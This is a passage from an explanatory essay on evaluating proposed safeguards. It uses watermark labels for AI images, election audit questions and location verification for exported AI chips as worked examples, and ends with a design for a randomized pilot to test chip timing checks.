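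People looking for a problem that a fashionable tool can solve may also find a better one than its promoters had in mind. Susser and colleagues suggest using watermarks to measure how much AI content is entering a music service or a collection of scientific papers, much as epidemiologists test wastewater instead of individual patients. Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of marked songs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. If it flags 1.89 percent of a million songs, then about 1 percent of the million carry the mark. Fewer than half of the flags are correct, so the service couldn't fairly remove a song just because it was flagged, but it would still have a good estimate of how many songs are marked.

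### Fashion or learning

Copying others can be reasonable. A small town that sees ten cities adopt a tool may assume that those cities had good reason to, and copying them saves it from having to investigate the tool itself. Ordinary learning can therefore produce the same rise in adoption as a fashion, and the same fall if early users find that the tool doesn't work. More than 80 percent of the companies in that survey dropped quality circles, which could mean that they lost interest or that they learned from experience that the circles didn't work.

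Even careful copying can spread a useless tool. Suppose ten agencies decide in turn, and each runs a private test that is right 70 percent of the time. The first two get favourable results and adopt the tool. The third gets an unfavourable result but adopts too, reasoning that two favourable results outweigh its own, and the rest follow for the same reason. Economists call this an information cascade. All ten adopted because of two tests, so an outsider who counts ten adopters would greatly overestimate the evidence. If the tool is useless, both tests will still be favourable 9 percent of the time.

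Abrahamson and Fairchild, in *Management Fashion*, tried to separate fashion from learning by looking at what people wrote. Writing about a technique was enthusiastic and poorly reasoned while the technique was gaining popularity, and more careful and qualified once it was in decline. They call this "superstitious collective learning". The pattern suggests that careful thinking tends to come too late, but articles may not reflect how managers decide, since a manager could read an enthusiastic article and still test the technique carefully.

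The stock-market studies provide stronger evidence of fashion. Where investors reversed most of their reaction within a month, they probably hadn't learned anything lasting about the company. The ".com" gains are more ambiguous because they lasted until the crash, and for a while investors could reasonably have believed that any link to the internet was valuable.

In *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, Abrahamson (1991) argued that the processes that spread efficient innovations can operate alongside those that spread inefficient ones. In a 1996 reply to critics, *Management fashion, academic fashion, and enduring truths*, Abrahamson rejected the view that fashions are purely psychological. Legislators who act at the same time may also be responding to the same event instead of to one another. *AI Watermarking* (2026) lists bills from California, New York and Wisconsin in the 2023–24 session,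 just after AI generators became widely available and before a presidential election.

For safeguards, the best clue to why a tool was chosen is whether adopters had any results to learn from. Burg and two colleagues found no documented results for blockchain aid projects in 2018, so later adopters could hardly have relied on published evidence, though they might have heard about results privately. To test whether agencies learn from results, researchers could compare those that saw an independent evaluation with similar agencies that saw only the publicity. If both groups adopted the tool equally often, whether or not the evaluation was favorable, learning would be a poor explanation for their choice.

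## How to test a proposed safeguard against its threat

Officials often have to decide on a safeguard before anyone has results from it. They can still work out what it could achieve by tracing the harm from cause to victim and checking where the tool would interrupt it. The procedure below applies Shostack's four questions to the common case where someone has already proposed a tool.

1. Name the harm and who causes it. "Misinformation" is too broad, because it covers both careless jokes and deliberate propaganda.
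2. State the tool's guarantee in one sentence, with its assumptions.
3. Trace the harm step by step and mark where the tool acts. Circulor's ledger came in at the first scan, when the smuggler had already finished.
4. Ask what the adversary does next. Some people give up when a method gets harder, while others switch to a route that the tool doesn't cover. If nearly all of them switch, the tool has moved the harm instead of reducing it.
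5. Compare the tool with the simplest alternative that costs about the same, such as a database, a phone call or two more inspectors. Wüst and Gervais's chart does this for blockchains.
6. Say who checks the output and what they will do about it. An alert sent to a mailbox that nobody reads prevents nothing.
7. Fix in advance what result would count as failure, with a number and a date. Otherwise supporters can point to whatever figure went up, such as the number of users.

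The first four steps require little more than a few hours and someone who knows how the harm happens, so evaluators can reject a poorly matched safeguard before anyone pays for a pilot.

### Questions borrowed from elections

Park and colleagues, who set out the five requirements for elections, also published a list of questions to ask about any new voting system. Most of the questions work just as well in other fields.

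| Question about a voting system | A similar question elsewhere |
|---|---|
| What does the system guarantee if one of the people involved is malicious? | What does an aid ledger guarantee if the agency that hosts it is dishonest? |
| Which plausible attacks did the designers leave out? | Did the designers of an age check consider a helpful older sister? |
| Does it prevent violations or only detect them? | Can an incident log do more than reveal a deletion afterwards? |
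| What happens after someone detects a violation? | What will a platform do when it finds a mark in a picture? |
| Does it rely on certain people behaving in a certain way? | Will site owners look at the certificate logs? |
| If most of the devices are compromised, what is the worst outcome, and would anyone notice? | What if the keys of a popular camera leak? |
| Has anyone without a financial stake reviewed it, and may they publish what they find? | Can outsiders measure how often a watermark detector is wrong? |

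The questions about ballot secrecy apply less well outside elections. Park and colleagues ask whether voters could prove to a third party how they voted. In an election they should not be able to, but a company that exports AI chips may want to prove to a third party where its chips are. Park and colleagues also require an election to produce evidence that would convince the losing side. This requirement does apply to arms treaties, in which each country has to convince a rival, but a hospital that wants to protect its own records has nobody comparable to convince.

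They warn that a system could have good answers to every question and still be insecure. They also distinguish between a system that someone could audit and one that someone does audit. Having an auditable system that no one audits is like keeping receipts to check a credit card bill and never comparing them. The sixth step above is meant to prevent this.

### Multiplying the shares

A safeguard usually works only if several steps happen in a row. Multiplying together the share of cases that get through each step gives a rough estimate of the safeguard's effect. A regulator could use this method to estimate how much labels on AI images would help.

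| Condition | Share of the row above | Images left |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful AI images | | 10,000 |
| Came from a tool that adds a mark | 60% | 6,000 |
| Still carry the mark when someone posts them | 70% | 4,200 |
| Appear with a label | 50% | 2,100 |
| Viewers act on the label | 30% | 630 |

The result is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.063, or 6.3 percent. In the last row, 30 percent of the viewers of 2,100 images equal in number the whole audience of 630 images, if the images have audiences of similar size. The labels leave almost 94 percent of the harm in place, even though none of the four shares looks hopeless by itself.

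Each share has to be conditional, meaning measured among the cases that got through the row above. If auditors upload fresh files from well-known generators and platforms label 80 percent of them, the regulator can't put 80 percent in the fourth row, because the harmful images that reach that row may have passed through several apps first.

Even correct averages can mislead if they combine different kinds of people. Suppose half of the 10,000 images come from careless users and half from deliberate deceivers, and platforms and viewers treat both groups' images alike.

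| | Careless | Deliberate | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came from a tool that adds a mark | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Of those, still carry the mark | 90% | 10% | 70% |
| Final effect | 12.2% | 0.45% | 6.3% |

The averages are the same as before, but the labels now do almost nothing about deliberate deception. If a deliberate fake causes ten times as much damage as a careless one, the labels prevent only about 1.5 percent of the damage. A regulator who named the harm precisely in the first step would have calculated the labels' effect on each group separately.

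The product also omits effects outside the chain. The true benefit could be larger if the fear of being detected stops some people from making fakes, or smaller if viewers come to trust unlabelled fakes more.

The regulator can first consider improving the smallest share. Raising the share of viewers who act from 30 to 40 percent lifts the result from 6.3 to 8.4 percent, whereas raising the share of images that keep their mark from 70 to 80 percent lifts it only to 7.2 percent. The choice may also depend on how long each change takes. Viewers' habits could take years to change, while a platform that already reads the marks could start showing labels within weeks. If that raised the labelled share from 50 to 90 percent, the result would be 11.3 percent. Improvements to the last three rows cannot raise the result above 60 percent, because the other 40 percent of the images never had a mark.

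### Smuggled AI chips

Location checks for exported AI chips are a live proposal to which the whole procedure applies. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces the rules, but it has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

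The harm occurs when smugglers, their customers and sometimes the companies in between get chips to Chinese users whom the rules are meant to exclude. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) describes likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise stresses that such estimates are very uncertain because they rest on detected schemes, and investigators and journalists have revealed just over ten. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, has called the diversion of controlled US products "insignificant".

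### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make companies verify where exported chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted over alleged smuggling (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). Supporters have since tried to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. On 18 November, Rehman wrote in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that negotiations were continuing and the final text was due in December. The Act was still not law at the end of November.

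The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The department could choose software, a hardware feature or regular on-site audits. The clause that sets this duty adds "to the maximum extent practicable" but doesn't give a number for "reliable", so the department would have to define failure itself.

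Nvidia has meanwhile acted without a law requiring it to. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, free software for monitoring chips in data centres. On 30 November 2026 it said that it would make the software mandatory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. These companies can use it to prove each chip's identity and location to BIS auditors, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after shipment.

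The software covers more than 100,000 chips, but Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia hasn't said how many chips it has sold in total, when the requirement starts or which models it includes, so the share of chips covered is unknown. The chips covered so far belong to customers who chose to use the software. The main argument for requiring it is that a company that buys chips for smugglers has little reason to volunteer.

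### What a fast reply proves

The best-known design is a timing check. A trusted server sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it with its private key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If *t* is the time for the round trip and *c* is the speed of light, the distance *d* between the server and the chip must satisfy

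d ≤ ct / 2

Suppose an exporter has declared that a chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a server in nearby Singapore gets a reply from it after 2 milliseconds. The chip is then within 300 kilometres of the server, which rules out all of China. A reply from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds.

A slow reply proves much less. If it takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,500 kilometres of the server, a range that includes both Johor and much of China. The chip may be in the wrong country, or a busy network may have delayed the message. Replies to several servers help, because each one places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. Every 0.2 milliseconds of delay adds about 30 kilometres to a circle's radius, which is also roughly the best accuracy that CSET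 expects, according to Voltgrid News. That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not neighbouring data centres.

If only this chip can sign with its key, and the server's clock and position are correct, then a chip that replied within *t* was no more than *ct*/2 from the server at that moment. To use this as evidence of smuggling, BIS also needs a record of where each chip is supposed to be. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study of the method from a policy institute, therefore recommends combining it with a central register of chips.

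Accounts differ on how Nvidia's own software works. Voltgrid News describes signed reports from the chips, a feature Nvidia supports only on its two newest chip generations. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the software also uses communication delays.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

A chip may pass from its designer to a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before a smuggler takes it across a border and a customer switches it on. The timing check works only once the chip is online, so it can't stop the first shipment, but it can give BIS a lead and make the next shipment riskier.

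Chinese companies that couldn't import restricted chips could also rent them in another country's data centre, because export controls dealt mainly with physical shipment. BIS (2026) announced a rule restricting this in November, saying that cloud computing had made remote access increasingly possible. Since 19 November, a data centre has needed a licence to use the controlled chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Smaller rentals appear to remain legal.

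A timing check can't distinguish any of these rentals from ordinary business, because a chip in Johor responds equally fast whether its user is a Malaysian hospital or an AI company in Beijing.

| Situation | What the timing check shows | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| A chip declared for Malaysia is running in China | No reply fast enough for Malaysia, which gives BIS a lead | An inspection to confirm it |
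| A Chinese company rents many chips in Malaysia without the new licence | Every chip is where it should be | Checks on customers and their owners |
| A Chinese company legally rents a few chips there | Every chip is where it should be | A change in the law, if lawmakers object |
| A smuggled chip is too old to support the check | Nothing | Inspections and informants |
| A Chinese company uses Chinese chips | Nothing | Nothing within US export controls |

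Data centres and exporters are now responsible for the second row. The rule requires them to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

Several simpler measures are alternatives to timing checks for detecting smuggled chips. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) summarises a Reuters finding that US authorities have already hidden tracking devices in selected shipments. The devices work earlier than a timing check, while the chips are still in transit, but they cover only shipments that officials already suspect. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to reward whistleblowers, who might also know about an illegal rental.

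The most direct alternative to timing checks is to send inspectors to count the chips. Feldgoise and two colleagues compared the two methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks. The simulations depend on assumptions about costs and smugglers, but a result that holds across so many scenarios is fairly strong evidence. They also reviewed mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and other ways of locating a chip. Only physical inspections and timing checks met their four criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They would still use inspectors to follow up.

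The follow-up may be the weakest part of the safeguard, because BIS has "extremely constrained resources", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. If timing checks flagged 500 sites a year and BIS could visit 50, most flagged sites would go unvisited. Money for twenty more inspectors could then help more than extending the checks to more chips.

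### Where sceptics go wrong

A sceptic who has seen several fashions fail may reject tools too quickly by demanding perfection. Feldgoise says that preventing all smuggling would be impossible and that the aim is to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings. Even a weak check can detect a large ring. Suppose a ring moves 500 chips, and each has only a 1 percent chance of triggering an alert that BIS follows up. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one such alert is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. Chips in one building tend to go offline together, so the real probability would be lower, but it could still be far above 1 percent.

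Park and colleagues apply the same reasoning to audits, which only need to detect faulty software with a high enough probability. That probability depends on the harm a missed violation could do, since a government can tolerate some smuggled chips more easily than one missing warhead.

Other objections judge a safeguard as if it had to work alone. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that a chip's location means little without context, because a chip in Singapore could be serving a US company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a strong objection to using location checks against illegal rentals, but a weak one to using them to find chips that were supposed to be in Singapore and are in Shenzhen. Customer checks can also provide some of the missing context.

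Three safeguards that each stop 40 percent of cases would together stop about 78 percent (1 − 0.6³) if they fail independently, but only 40 percent if they all miss the same cases. Voatz's receipts, ledger and printed ballots were closer to the second situation, since a compromised phone could falsify the data for all three. It is therefore useful to ask whether one cause could defeat every layer.

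Sceptics may also treat a sponsor's motive as proof that its proposal is wrong. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) urges Congress to pass the Act, and GeoComply sells location checks. On the other side, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents companies that would have to carry out the checks, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, who supports the Act, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed this.

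Ignoring everyone with a stake in a proposal would exclude most people who understand the chips. A motive is a good reason to ask for evidence that others can check, but who sells the software doesn't affect the physics of a timing signal.

The association's objection is also out of date. In March, the association called the mandates potentially infeasible, but eight months later its member Nvidia announced a location requirement for some of its customers. The announcement doesn't show that the software catches smugglers. Zero-knowledge proofs for AI models also improved within months.

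It helps to write down the reason for a rejection and what would reverse it. "No, because a proof takes 18 days; look again when it takes an hour" is easy to revise, unlike "Zero-knowledge proofs are hype", which no particular result would contradict. It also helps to record what would reverse an approval, since a tool can get weaker, as the doubts about elliptic curves showed in December 2026.

### A pilot that could settle the dispute

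People disagree about several aspects of chip checks. The industry association doubted that they were feasible, and Tech Policy Press doubts that they would be useful. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that they could make the chips less secure. Supporters, including the CAIS Action Fund, argue that BIS could also approve more exports if it could verify where they went. A single pilot can't resolve all these questions, so the organisers should first ask each side what result would change its mind.

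To test whether timing checks find diverted chips better than inspectors do, BIS could randomly assign 100 of 200 foreign data centres to timing checks and the rest to extra inspections that cost the same. Random assignment matters because volunteers are probably the most honest operators. A team with no stake in the result would then count the chips at all 200 sites by serial number to find what each method had missed.

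Real diversion might be too rare to show whether the safeguard works. If 2 percent of sites had lost chips, a group of 100 sites would include none of them about 13 percent of the time. The organisers could therefore add test cases. With the owners' consent, they would move one batch of chips from each of 40 sites in the timing group to another permitted site at least 200 kilometres away, without telling the staff who review the alerts.

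Both sides would agree on the thresholds before the test began. For example, the checks would fail if they flagged fewer than 32 of the 40 moved batches, or if they raised false alarms at more than three of the other 60 sites. A method that detects 90 percent of moves would flag at least 32 about 98 percent of the time, while one that detects 60 percent would do so less than 1 percent of the time. With only five moved batches, chance could easily determine the result. The organisers would also promise to publish the figures whatever they were.

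This design tests detection among operators who cooperate, so it would probably overstate how many smuggled chips the checks would find. It also can't measure how many smugglers the checks would deter. For that, BIS could introduce the requirement for some customers, again chosen at random, a year before others and compare how many chips go missing in each group. The worry about new security weaknesses needs a separate test, in which outside specialists examine the software and are free to publish what they find.

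The organisers should also record what happens after each alert. If the checks flag 36 of the 40 batches but BIS staff look into only five of the alerts within a month, the safeguard as a whole has failed the test, even though the timing software worked.
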